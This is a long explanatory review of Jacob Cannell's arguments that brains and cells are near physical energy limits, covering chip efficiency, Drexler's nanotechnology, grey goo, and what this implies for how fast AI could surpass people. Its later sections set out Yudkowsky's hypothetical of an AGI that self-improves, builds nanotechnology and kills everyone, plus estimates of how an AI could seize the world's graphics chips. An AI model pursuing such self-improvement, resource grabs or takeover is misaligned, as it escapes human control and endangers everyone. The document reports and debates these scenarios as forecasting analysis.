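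In 2023 IBM reported a chip with 64 such grids that multiplied with 8-bit inputs and outputs at 9.76 trillion operations per joule, or about 100 femtojoules per operation. In a more precise mode it performed 2.48 trillion operations per joule, or about 400 femtojoules each. If IBM counted the multiplication and the addition separately, as chip makers often do, each multiply-accumulate used twice as much energy.

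That is at or above what the brain uses and about a hundred times Cannell's minimum. Circuits at the grid's edges also use a lot of energy converting numbers to voltages and currents back to numbers. The stored conductances are noisy and drift over time, so it is hard to hold a weight to 8 bits of precision.

Brain-inspired chips such as Intel's Loihi 2, which Chiel and colleagues describe, save energy by doing fewer operations. They compute when a spike arrives and do little otherwise.

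The table compares the figures in femtojoules. The operations differ in size, so the last column matters as much as the energy figure.

| Hardware | Energy | Basis | What one operation is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell's minimum | 1.6 | calculated | 8-bit analog multiplication |
| Brain | 20 to 200 | total power divided by events | synaptic event, with all upkeep |
| Nvidia H100 | 177 | rated power and speed | 8-bit operation |
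| IBM's analog chip | 100 to 400 | measured | 8-bit operation |
| Conventional transistors at the end of the roadmap | 120 | modelled | 8-bit multiplication |
| Adiabatic transistors, run slowly | 0.05 | modelled | 8-bit multiplication |
| Superconducting gates of Wang et al., with ideal cooling | a few hundred | measured, cooling calculated | one logic gate |
| Vortex memory, with ideal cooling | 0.000014 | estimated | one bit flip |

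The table omits Ice River because its published results are ratios. All the measured energy figures are close to the brain's or higher. The figures far below the brain's come from models or are for flipping a single bit.

### Is it fair to leave these machines out?

One of Cannell's critics thought Cannell conceded too much by using the word "conventional." The critic said that claiming the brain is near thermodynamic limits sounds as if physics forbids anything better. Cannell had argued only that the brain is near the best possible unless someone makes progress on reversible computing, which looks hard. Cannell agreed with the critic that this longer version "doesn't pack the punch" of the shorter one.

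On this reading, the headline claim depends on how hard the engineering is. Frank described the remaining challenges as difficult but not insurmountable in slides for Sandia National Laboratories, where he worked before Vaire. He told Open Philanthropy that reversible computing had received perhaps tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing. So the lack of a good reversible computer is fairly weak evidence that one can't be built.

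Cannell replied by comparing Yudkowsky to someone who warns that an upcoming bomb test will set fire to the atmosphere. To answer that warning, he said, he only had to show that this bomb wouldn't do it, not that no future device ever could. As Cannell understood it, Yudkowsky's scenario starts with an AI on ordinary graphics chips in the near future, so only machines that someone can build in time are relevant.

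The record since 2022 supports Cannell on timing. Nearly five years after his post, the best published reversible logic saves less than a third of its energy, and Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's silicon as a proof of concept. Frank said in 2020 that the change might take decades even after the fundamental problems were solved. Cannell's remark about a lone researcher holds up less well, because Vaire now has working silicon. The company's website says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Vaire has a commercial interest in saying so, but outsiders will at least be able to see whether it meets its plan for 2027 or 2028.

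So leaving these machines out seems reasonable in forecasts about the hardware of the next few years. It is much less reasonable in an argument about what an AI far more capable than people could design, because the difficulty of an engineering problem depends on who is working on it. One commenter accused Cannell of switching between current and future technology. Cannell answered that he did so only because his opponents kept applying his claims about one to the other.

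The qualifier also doesn't exclude everything it needs to. Reversible logic and optical links escape Cannell's limit by recovering their signal energy or losing very little of it, and he can fairly say that he excluded them from the start. But millivolt relays are irreversible and lose their signal energy on every cycle, as neurons do. To exclude them, he must either rely on the tile model, which the coaxial cable contradicts, or judge that nobody will get them to work at scale.

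## Could machines be built that use energy far better than living cells?

Cannell's argument about the brain is part of a wider claim about cells. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he writes that cells copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the least energy possible, and that even a superintelligence could not design significantly better nanotechnology. In the sequel, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he calls cells "pareto optimal nanobots" and adds that brains are reasonably efficient for something built from cells.

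An older tradition holds instead that machines could use energy far better than living cells. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and in technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992), that people could build machines from stiff, diamond-like parts a few nanometres across. In his designs, tools press reactive fragments of molecules together at chosen places, a method called mechanosynthesis. Nobody has built a factory that works this way, so all the energy figures for one come from calculations.

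### Copying a letter of DNA

Cannell argued that the Landauer bound applies to a cell copying its DNA, because copying a bit overwrites whatever was there before, so the cell has to erase information in its surroundings. He made this argument in the discussion below a question by Noosphere89 (2022), *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*

DNA has four kinds of letter, called nucleotides, so each position holds 2 bits. The copying enzyme, DNA polymerase, takes the matching letter from the surrounding water and attaches it to the growing strand. If all four kinds are equally common in the water, picking out one kind lowers the entropy by k ln 4, which requires releasing at least 1.4 kT of heat. The cell uses about two ATP molecules per letter, or about 40 kT, which is 29 times this minimum, though perhaps a quarter of that energy stays in the new chemical bond.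 The ratio is similar for proteins, where choosing one of 20 amino acids needs at least kT ln 20, or 3 kT, and the cell uses about four ATP, or 80 kT.

A biomedical engineering student who posts as DirectedEvolution pointed out that one ATP molecule supplies almost 30 times the Landauer limit for one bit, which seems to leave room for a tenfold improvement. Cannell suspected that the student had confused the limit for reliable operations with the limit for unreliable ones.

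As with erasing a bit, reliability alone hardly changes the minimum energy. But a polymerase, like other proteins, has no outside controller, so it needs energy to keep moving in one direction. If each letter released only 1 kT, the enzyme would step backwards 37% as often as forwards, compared with less than 1% at 5 kT. It therefore uses several kT per letter for speed, and a bacterial polymerase adds about 1,000 letters a second.

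Cells use much of the rest to reduce errors, through a process called kinetic proofreading that John Hopfield and Jacques Ninio proposed separately in the 1970s. A wrong letter binds less tightly than the right one. If the difference is 4.6 kT, a single test lets through one wrong letter in a hundred, since exp(−4.6) is about 0.01. A second test of the same kind could reduce the errors to one in 10,000, but only if letters cannot skip the first test by binding directly at the second. To prevent this, the cell separates the tests with a step that releases a lot of energy and so almost never runs backwards. In DNA copying, the polymerase attaches a letter, and another part of the enzyme can then cut it off if it fits badly.

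After repairs, about one error per billion DNA letters remains. The bacterium *E. coli* places 9.2 million letters each time it copies its genome, so it makes about one mistake per hundred copies. At an error rate of one in a hundred, it would make 92,000 mistakes per copy.

So most of the 40 kT does useful work. Since a dependable protein step takes roughly 20 kT, the polymerase is close to the best a machine of its kind can do. A copier that ran on an external schedule could in principle get much closer to 1.4 kT.

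Copying DNA is only a small part of what a cell does, though. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) estimates that one *E. coli* cell uses 1.2 × 10^-8 joules of energy from glucose to make another. Joining the letters of its DNA takes about 1/7,600 of that energy.

Another participant cited *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, in which the physicist Jeremy England considered the whole bacterium. The faster something copies itself and the longer the copies last, the more heat it must release to keep the process from running in reverse. England calculated that *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum for its growth rate, durability and internal entropy, and he deliberately set that minimum low. This is better evidence for Cannell than the DNA figure. It limits how much a designer could improve on *E. coli* while keeping those three properties the same,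 but a machine that didn't have to grow as fast or last as long would have a different minimum.

We can't infer much about the brain from either result, because a neuron with nearly perfect pumps can still use hundreds of millions of pump cycles to send a few bits.

### Drexler's figures

Drexler's computers would use rods instead of wires. A rod would slide one way for 1 and the other way for 0, and its position would determine whether a knob on it blocks another rod that crosses it. Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules*, put the loss at about 10^-21 joules for each "lock" operation, roughly one logic gate switching. That is a third of the Landauer bound at body temperature, so it could apply only to operations that discard almost no information.

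According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a whole rod computer running at about a gigahertz would carry out 10^16 instructions per joule. It would give off 10^12 watts of heat per cubic metre, about 50 million times as much as the same volume of brain. A 20-watt version would fit into 0.02 cubic millimetres. A cube that small would have to shed about 45 times as much heat per unit of surface as the graphics chips Cannell described, so a designer would have to spread the parts out.

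LessWrong commenter Muireall argued in 2023 that Drexler's estimates of energy loss are far too low. Friction and random thermal jostling come from the same contacts between parts, so a rod with more friction is also harder to hold in position. Drexler's friction figure is about what a flawless block of solid diamond could achieve, and Muireall calculated that separate rods sliding against each other would lose at least 100 to 1,000 times more energy. A larger, slower design could still work, but Muireall doubted it would compete with transistors.

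If the same correction applies to Merkle's figure, each gate would use 10^-19 to 10^-18 joules, which is no better than the slowly run adiabatic transistors that Frank and Edwards modelled. An 8-bit multiplication with 512 gate operations would then use up to 5 × 10^-16 joules. This is still at least 40 times less than the brain uses per synaptic event, but it counts only the energy used by the gates.

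Drexler's figures for making things cover a much wider range. The table gives the energy used per kilogram of product.

| Process | Joules per kilogram | Compared with *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* growing on glucose | 4.8 × 10^7 | 1 |
| *Nanosystems*, nearly reversible mills | 10^5 | about 500 times less |
| *Nanosystems*, chemical transformations | 10^8 | about twice as much |
| Freitas and Merkle's assembler, placing carbon atoms | 5.6 × 10^7 | slightly more |

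Freitas and Merkle describe the energy efficiency of their assembler as "very low". They assume it loses the full energy of every bond it forms, or about 1.1 × 10^-18 joules per carbon atom. A machine that works this way has no advantage over a bacterium. The bacterium's figure overstates its losses, because perhaps 40% of the energy in the glucose is still in the new cell.

Only the mills would use much less energy than a cell. At 10^5 joules per kilogram, they would lose about half a kT for each carbon atom, so they would have to recover nearly all the energy released as bonds form. As with computers, the claimed advantage depends on reversible operation. Drexler outlined a factory that, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, would turn small organic molecules into a one-kilogram object in about an hour. It would draw 28 watts at the bottom of the energy range and 28 kilowatts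 at the top.

### The grey goo dispute

*Engines of Creation* also warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real ones. Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* quotes this passage. The idea of runaway machines that turn the living world into copies of themselves became known as grey goo. Drexler later wrote that the ideas behind it were obsolete within a few years. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), he argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines.

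The idea remains part of the AI debate because Yudkowsky used "diamondoid bacteria" as his example of what a hostile AI could build, as *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* recounts. The LessWrong writer bhauth replied in *Grey goo is unlikely* (2023). The post lists 15 ways in which tiny machines might improve on life and rejects nearly all of them. Its main argument runs as follows:

1. A self-replicating machine must carry out many chemical reactions selectively, and use favourable reactions to drive unfavourable ones. That takes molecules that change shape, as enzymes do.
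2. Molecules that change shape have weak internal bonds. They fall apart at high temperatures, and at ordinary temperatures they shake too much for a rigid arm to place atoms accurately.
3. Without water, the small parts inside the machine would stick together. A vacuum would leak, and pumping it out would use too much energy.
4. Building diamond requires a high vacuum and ingredients reactive enough to destroy any enzyme. Nothing can remove carbon from diamond at low temperatures, so a machine with a diamond shell could not divide.

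In bhauth's view, the designer ends up needing ribosomes and amino acids anyway, which makes the mechanical arms redundant. The chemist Richard Smalley had made a related objection years earlier, in a debate with Drexler that Baum introduced in *Drexler Smalley Debate*. He said that controlling a reaction takes something very much like an enzyme.

Thomas Kwa, who wrote the most popular reply, objected that the post hardly engages with *Nanosystems*, which has designs for vacuum pumps and for holding parts steady. A tool that places each atom according to a plan doesn't need to recognise molecules as an enzyme does, and parts fixed by strong bonds can't clump. A shell made of panels could unfold to let the machine divide. Kwa also thought similar reasoning would have ruled out aircraft larger than birds. Another commenter noted that the argument fails if even one or two of its many steps are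 wrong.

Kwa seems right that creating the vacuum would take little energy. Emptying a space the size of a bacterium against atmospheric pressure takes about 10^-13 joules, or 1/120,000 of what *E. coli* uses to reproduce. Leaks are a better objection, since the machine would have to keep pumping. bhauth replied that the panels of Kwa's shell would not be airtight. In a later review of the post, bhauth wrote that they had learned more chemistry and had not changed their mind.

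The post is most convincing about machines that must survive in the wild, gather their own energy and materials, and reproduce. Bacteria do this very well, and some double in 20 minutes. The argument is much weaker for a factory supplied with pure ingredients and power, which is what Drexler proposed. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* discusses such manufacturing separately from self-replicating machines. GiveWell expects the manufacturing, if anyone achieves it, to make computers and materials far cheaper, but is highly uncertain whether self-replicating machines are possible.

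### Birds and aircraft

Another LessWrong user, Vaniver, told Cannell that birds may use fewer calories per mile than jets, but jets are better for speed or carrying passengers, so thermodynamic efficiency alone would not lead an airline to choose birds. DirectedEvolution similarly argued that even if natural cells were perfect at reproducing, an engineer could design far better ones for a particular job. Cannell replied that his claim concerned only biological goals, not human uses.

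That reply concedes a lot, because people mostly want nanotechnology for other reasons, such as stronger materials. A commenter on bhauth's post put the strength of common biological materials at about 0.15 gigapascals, against about 6 for the best polyethylene fibres and 30 for graphene or diamond. Spider silk reaches about 1, so the gap is smaller than the commenter suggested but still large. Yudkowsky has suggested that evolution had little reason to make stronger bones if muscles tear first. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, bhauth answers that stronger bones could also be lighter, which would help an animal. If so, cells probably have no way to grow much stronger bone in water at body temperature, conditions that don't restrict a factory.

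Another reason is to make products that justify using a lot of energy. One commenter observed that each generation of chip factories uses more energy per transistor, but the transistors run faster on less power. They suggested using biology to grow things in bulk and dry machinery to make computers.

Machines already use energy more efficiently than cells at some tasks. Crops typically store only about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, while an ordinary solar panel turns 20% into electricity. Cannell defends photosynthesis by comparing the panel's 20% with the 28% of light energy that chlorophyll captures in its first chemical products, but plants lose most of that energy in later steps. bhauth considers the cell's main sugar-burning pathways optimal, but claims to have designed a more efficient way to fix carbon dioxide.

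### What has been built

Experiments on designed molecular machines are still far from Drexler's factories or living cells. In 2003 a group in Japan used the tip of a bench-top atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back by mechanical contact alone, a simple form of mechanosynthesis.

In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester reported a machine closer to a ribosome. A ring-shaped molecule moves along a thread, picks up amino acids in order and joins them into a short chain. The machine took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds around 20 a second. In 2022, Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich built a rotary motor from folded DNA. An alternating electric field, applied through the surrounding liquid, turned it at up to 250 revolutions a minute, or about 4 a second, whereas the rotor in ATP synthase can turn more than 100 times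 a second. Neither device can copy itself.

No experiment has tested Drexler's energy figures. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, which goes through his book chapter by chapter, ends with a plan for experiments.

Biologists have gone further by redesigning cells. Commenters on bhauth's post suggested rewriting a bacterium's genetic code, which would protect it from existing viruses. Evolution could hardly do this, because it would have to change the whole genome at once. In 2025 researchers in Cambridge described Syn57, a strain of *E. coli* that uses only 57 of the 64 three-letter words in the standard code. It grows more slowly than ordinary *E. coli*.

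## Would a near-optimal brain limit how far and how fast AI can surpass people?

Cannell used his conclusions about brains, chips and cells to forecast how quickly AI would overtake people. He argued that if the brain is near a physical limit, AI has little room for sudden improvement once it matches us. His critics replied that an AI can use far more energy than a brain, and that software can improve without new physics. Cannell largely accepted the point about energy for early AI systems, so the dispute came to depend on how much software could improve.

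### From efficiency to takeoff

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* considers how much hardware could still improve once engineers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can. If the brain is a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware that matches it could still improve a millionfold. Cannell estimates this would take perhaps two decades of Moore's law, the long trend in which chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. An intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI, might compress those decades into a much shorter time. If the brain is already near the limit, building AGI uses up most of the possible gains and takeoff is slower.

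A millionfold gain is 20 doublings, so reaching it in two decades requires one doubling a year. At one doubling every two years, it would take four decades.

Cannell later used this to argue that in a slow takeoff, researchers would get many attempts at giving a superintelligence the right goals, for example by testing AI systems inside simulated worlds. This was a reply to Yudkowsky, who expects AI's abilities to jump so suddenly that people get only one attempt.

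Cannell was arguing against a specific scenario, which he describes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. A team uses ordinary chips to build an AGI slightly smarter than people. The AGI repeatedly rewrites its own code to become smarter. When the software gains run out, it designs nanotechnology that makes far better computers, and it kills everyone within days or hours. Cannell thought this could happen only if the brain's hardware and software were both very inefficient, leaving machines a great deal of room to do better.

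Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this reading. He pointed out that an AI cannot change the energy efficiency of its chips by rewriting its code, and said that Yudkowsky did not think it could. Habryka seems right that thermodynamic limits therefore don't affect the software stage. Cannell answered that they matter for the nanotechnology stage, where Yudkowsky expects the largest hardware gains. Habryka also said that better hardware was only one of many ways to get an AI much smarter than people.

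### A week with all the world's chips

On LessWrong, a hard takeoff is often called "foom". In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell worked out what one would require. He wrote the intelligence of an AI, I, roughly as

I = the smaller of (I/FLOP × FLOP/joule × joules) and (I/FLOP × FLOP/dollar × dollars)

where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Either energy or money sets the limit, whichever runs out first. A sudden gain of several orders of magnitude has to come from better software, better hardware or more resources. The physical limit on computing restricts only one of these terms, the FLOP per joule.

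New chips take months or years to design and make, so a takeoff lasting days would have to use existing ones. Cannell estimated how far that could go:

1. Over about 32 years, a human brain does computation equivalent to between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP on graphics chips. He took this as the amount needed to train a human-level AI.
2. In early 2023 the world had fewer than a million high-end graphics chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP a second. Working together for a week, they could do about 6 × 10^26.
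3. Each further level of ability takes ten times as much training as the one before.

If human-level AI takes 10^26 FLOP, the next level takes 10^27, which would occupy all of those chips for 12 days. If human-level AI takes 10^24, the AI could climb two levels in about 30 hours and would be halfway through the third at the end of the week. Cannell rounds this up to perhaps three levels.

The AI would also have to obtain the chips. Cannell, who helped build a market for renting them, estimated that only about a tenth were available to rent. Renting all of them would cost over $20 million a day, and splitting one training run between machines around the world might reduce the useful computation by a factor of 10 to 100. He concluded that a hard takeoff was possible but unlikely. He said it would become more plausible if human-level AI needed only the low end of his range, if engineers learned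 to train AI on scattered machines, or if the rental market grew much larger.

This is a better argument against a hard takeoff than any about synapses or wires, because it depends on how many chips exist. Its weak point is the third step, which assumes that an AI can only improve through a larger training run. A commenter expected AI systems to improve mostly through small adjustments to existing models and new ways of combining them, with only occasional large runs. Cannell replied that large runs would stay important because they were the only way for models of the time to gain much lasting knowledge.

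### More power than a skull allows

Habryka's main objection was that a superintelligence would "just make a brain the size of a factory". He thought one power plant's output would probably be enough for it to overpower humanity. Vaniver had made a similar point under the original post, arguing that the brain runs on so little power because food was scarce when it evolved, whereas running a graphics chip at 200 watts costs almost nothing. Adding a second chip to a computer is also only a minor hassle, while nobody can add a second brain to their body.

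Habryka put the room for growth at 10 to 30 orders of magnitude, but the upper end is too high. Ten orders of magnitude more power than a 20-watt brain uses is 200 gigawatts, while 30 orders would take the output of about 50,000 Suns. A one-gigawatt power plant supplies nearly eight orders of magnitude more power than a brain uses, which is plenty for his argument.

The table shows how many brain-sized AI systems different amounts of power could run. The first column of results uses Cannell's 2022 estimate that 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 such systems on about a megawatt, if researchers knew how the brain learns. The second column is for machines as efficient as the brain, and the third is for machines a thousand times more efficient.

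| Power supply | 1 kilowatt each | 20 watts each | 0.02 watts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large power plant, 1 gigawatt | 1 million | 50 million | 50 billion |
| All data centres in 2024, 47 gigawatts | 47 million | 2.4 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| 5 terawatts, Cannell's upper figure for world power production | 5 billion | 250 billion | 250 trillion |

If the brain is at the limit, only the last column is out of reach. Cannell himself predicts in his post that machines will eventually need only about 10 watts per brain-sized system, which would allow up to a trillion of them and make the economy at least a hundred times larger. A trillion such systems would use 10 terawatts, twice the figure in the table. His claim about the brain therefore leaves room for far more thinking than humanity does now.

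Cannell replied to Habryka that a gigawatt could run about a million graphics chips, but that Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 of its best chips a year and such a data centre would cost over $100 billion. He doubted that even 100,000 copies of the model it could train would disempower humanity.

He also estimated that electricity and cooling for a one-kilowatt system would cost about $2,000 a year. Renting the hardware would cost about $5,000 a year in total, or at least $20,000 with the chips that large companies use. AI would then be perhaps ten times cheaper than a programmer or researcher, and little or no cheaper than low-paid labour. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that $2,000 a year is nothing for an AGI. Cannell agreed that energy was probably not a tight constraint on early AGI, but he still thought it would constrain a superintelligence, since anything able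 to overpower humanity would need about as much computation as humanity does.

Byrnes questioned that last step. He noted that Hitler and Stalin each took control of a large part of humanity with a single brain, so a few thousand brains' worth of chips might be enough. He also argued that an AI using a thousand times the brain's power, about 20 kilowatts, would still cost less to run than a minimum-wage worker. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $2 an hour. The world would run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity for them, so he thought nothing important about AI risk depended on the dispute over wires. Cannell largely agreed, but said energy efficiency matters a great deal for robots, which have to carry their power supply.

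A better objection to the factory-sized brain is that training it would take too much computation. One commenter assumed that human-level AI takes 10^28 FLOP to train, and applied a rule from language-model research that training data should grow in proportion to model size. Training computation then grows with the square of model size, so a model 10,000 times larger needs 10^36 FLOP, which would take Cannell's million chips about 30 million years. A factory could still run many copies of a smaller model, as a company employs many people. The commenter expected AI systems somewhat smarter than us to make human labour obsolete long before anyone trained a brain of that size.

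### Better software on the same chips

Byrnes had raised the other main objection in a 2022 comment on the original post. He expected AI to match some of the brain's abilities while using far more power, because companies would be willing to run a useful program on hundreds of kilowatts. After that, it could improve quickly through better code, more training or more chips. He left out better chips because making them takes too long to affect a takeoff lasting days or weeks.

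Cannell answered that software was probably near its limit too. He argued that evolution had explored the possible designs for hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in several lineages, and that researchers had arrived at much the same solution, large neural networks trained on a lot of data. In video games, he said, programmers needed only a few years to get the most out of each new machine, and no programmer will ever run a modern game engine on an old Atari console. He thought he had found software improvements worth perhaps a few orders of magnitude, but expected AGI to need most of them just to work.

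He admitted that this argument was softer than his argument about hardware. A critic put it more strongly, saying that Cannell at least had a complete argument that no device could greatly outperform the brain on certain physical measures, but had nothing like that for software that reasons. His main evidence was that vision takes the brain few steps. Commenters raised several more specific objections:

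- Neurons are slow, so evolution could not have found a method that needs a thousand steps in a row for each image, even if it used far fewer operations overall. Cannell replied that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it carries out one instruction at a time.
- Einstein's brain used about as much power as anyone else's. If better organisation made that much difference, an AI could go further in the same direction. Cannell thought fame exaggerates the gap between top scientists and their rivals. He added that if much greater ability were possible, the 100 billion people who have ever lived should include someone ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann.
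- Humans outgrew other animals very quickly on brains that work much like theirs. Cannell attributes this to language, which lets people pass on what they learn, and says that such a change can happen only once. Others answered that AI systems can copy whole minds, whereas a scientist's unwritten skills die with them.

The most able people so far are weak evidence of how capable a brain could be. One commenter cited genetic studies in which differences in IQ, like differences in height, come mostly from many common gene variants with small effects. If that is right, nobody has ever had all the favourable variants.

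Making AI hardware as energy-efficient as the brain may make AI harder to copy. A graphics chip keeps its weights in ordinary memory, so a trained model can be copied exactly, which gives AI an advantage over brains. Hardware as efficient as the brain would probably store each weight in an imperfect analog device, and Cannell expected this to make copying harder. Another commenter thought engineers would solve the problem quickly, for example by training a second machine to imitate the first.

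A critic also argued that Yudkowsky needs only one route to a hard takeoff, so Cannell has to rule out all of them. Even if software could not improve, an AI that designed much better hardware would be enough. Cannell agreed that it would, but thought, based on the engineering literature, that this was very unlikely in the near term. Reversible and other unusual hardware has progressed slowly since then, which supports him, though people did that work without help from an AI smarter than themselves.

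Cannell eventually told Habryka that if AI had no easy route to nanotechnology, the main crux was how much software could improve. He also denied ever claiming that AI could not surpass people, and called it obvious that AIs will become much smarter than humans, mainly because they will run faster and use much more power. Readers could easily have missed this, because *Brain Efficiency* stresses that a superintelligence could think only a little faster on equivalent hardware.

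### How the forecasts fared

Cannell's forecast about software is hard to judge because he ruled out only a sudden gain. If better software and chips together cut the cost of a given level of ability tenfold every year, that cost would fall a millionfold in six years, much sooner than the two decades he allowed for a millionfold improvement in hardware.

Better chips would explain little of such a fall. In 2023 Habryka offered to bet $1,000 that the computation a dollar buys would keep doubling at least every three years. Even doubling every two years is only a 1.4-fold gain a year, so a roughly sevenfold yearly gain would have to come from software.

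Cannell could fairly answer that a tenfold gain per year is only about 21% a month, not a jump within days. But several years of such gains would be hard to reconcile with his view that the software was already close to its limit.

Some of Cannell's critics expected something in between. One commenter described a slower kind of foom, in which a company builds an AI researcher as good as its own staff, then makes many copies and uses them to build the next one. Cannell said much of this sounded almost like something he would write. Another commenter expected software to improve by one to three orders of magnitude before the need for new hardware held it back, with perhaps a hundredfold gain over 6 to 12 months. That is far slower than the takeoff Cannell was arguing against, but the commenter still found it frightening.

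Cannell also predicted in 2023 that AGI would need roughly as much training computation as GPT-4, which he put at about 10^25 FLOP. He regarded GPT-4 as not quite AGI, and thought that AGI would take a bit more computation or better methods. Companies have since trained models on many times 10^25 FLOP. If none of those models counts as AGI, his figure was too low for the first AGI, though it might be enough for a later one built with better methods. He also warned that FLOP might be the wrong measure. By his estimate, a brain reads its stored weights 10^23 to 10^25 times in its first 30 years or so, while GPT-4's training involved only about 10^22 such reads.

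His forecast about the total amount of computing looks better. In 2022 he estimated that Nvidia had produced the equivalent of 5 million brains in 2021, and that graphics chips would overtake all the world's brains in about a decade. Going from 5 million to 8 billion brains takes between ten and eleven doublings, so his forecast fits output doubling every year. He wrote that output was growing by 200% a year, but that strictly means tripling, which would reach 8 billion in less than seven years.

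Electricity use gives a rough check on Cannell's forecast. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. That is the power of about 2.4 billion brains, though much of it goes to ordinary computing. The agency expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, the power of 5.4 billion brains. How much thinking that power could support depends on how close chips come to the brain's efficiency, so these figures can't settle the forecast.

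Two other forecasts are still undecided. Cannell and Habryka never agreed on terms for their bet, which would have run until 2029. Cannell later said he should have taken a narrow version of it, because Nvidia's H100 cost more than its predecessor in proportion to its extra speed. He also endorsed a model of economic growth with a "singularity" in about 2047, when growth becomes mathematically infinite. Progress in that model is smooth but speeds up enormously near the end, so his "slow" takeoff would still transform the world within a few decades.

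### The argument returns in 2025

*Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the classic scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes had long thought that the brain learns differently from today's neural networks, and had declined to explain the difference publicly because he thought the information could be dangerous.

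A commenter who mostly agreed with Cannell's three posts argued that the real bottleneck is how quickly a machine can follow connections stored in its memory. Using unchecked figures from a chatbot, they suggested that matching the brain by this measure would take about 5,000 modern graphics chips, which would use about 3.5 megawatts, or 175,000 times the brain's power. If the estimate is anywhere near right, someone with one or two chips could not do anything dangerous with a new kind of AI, but a large company still could.

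The reply, much like Habryka's in 2023, was that hardware more efficient than the brain is only one of many ways for AI to surpass people, and that computers already do so in many areas without it. Another participant pointed out that computation was getting cheaper. They estimated a human lifetime of it at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. A single chip running at 10^15 FLOP a second would take almost ten years to do that much computation, but a thousand could do it in three and a half days. The participant gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade even if progress in language models stalled.
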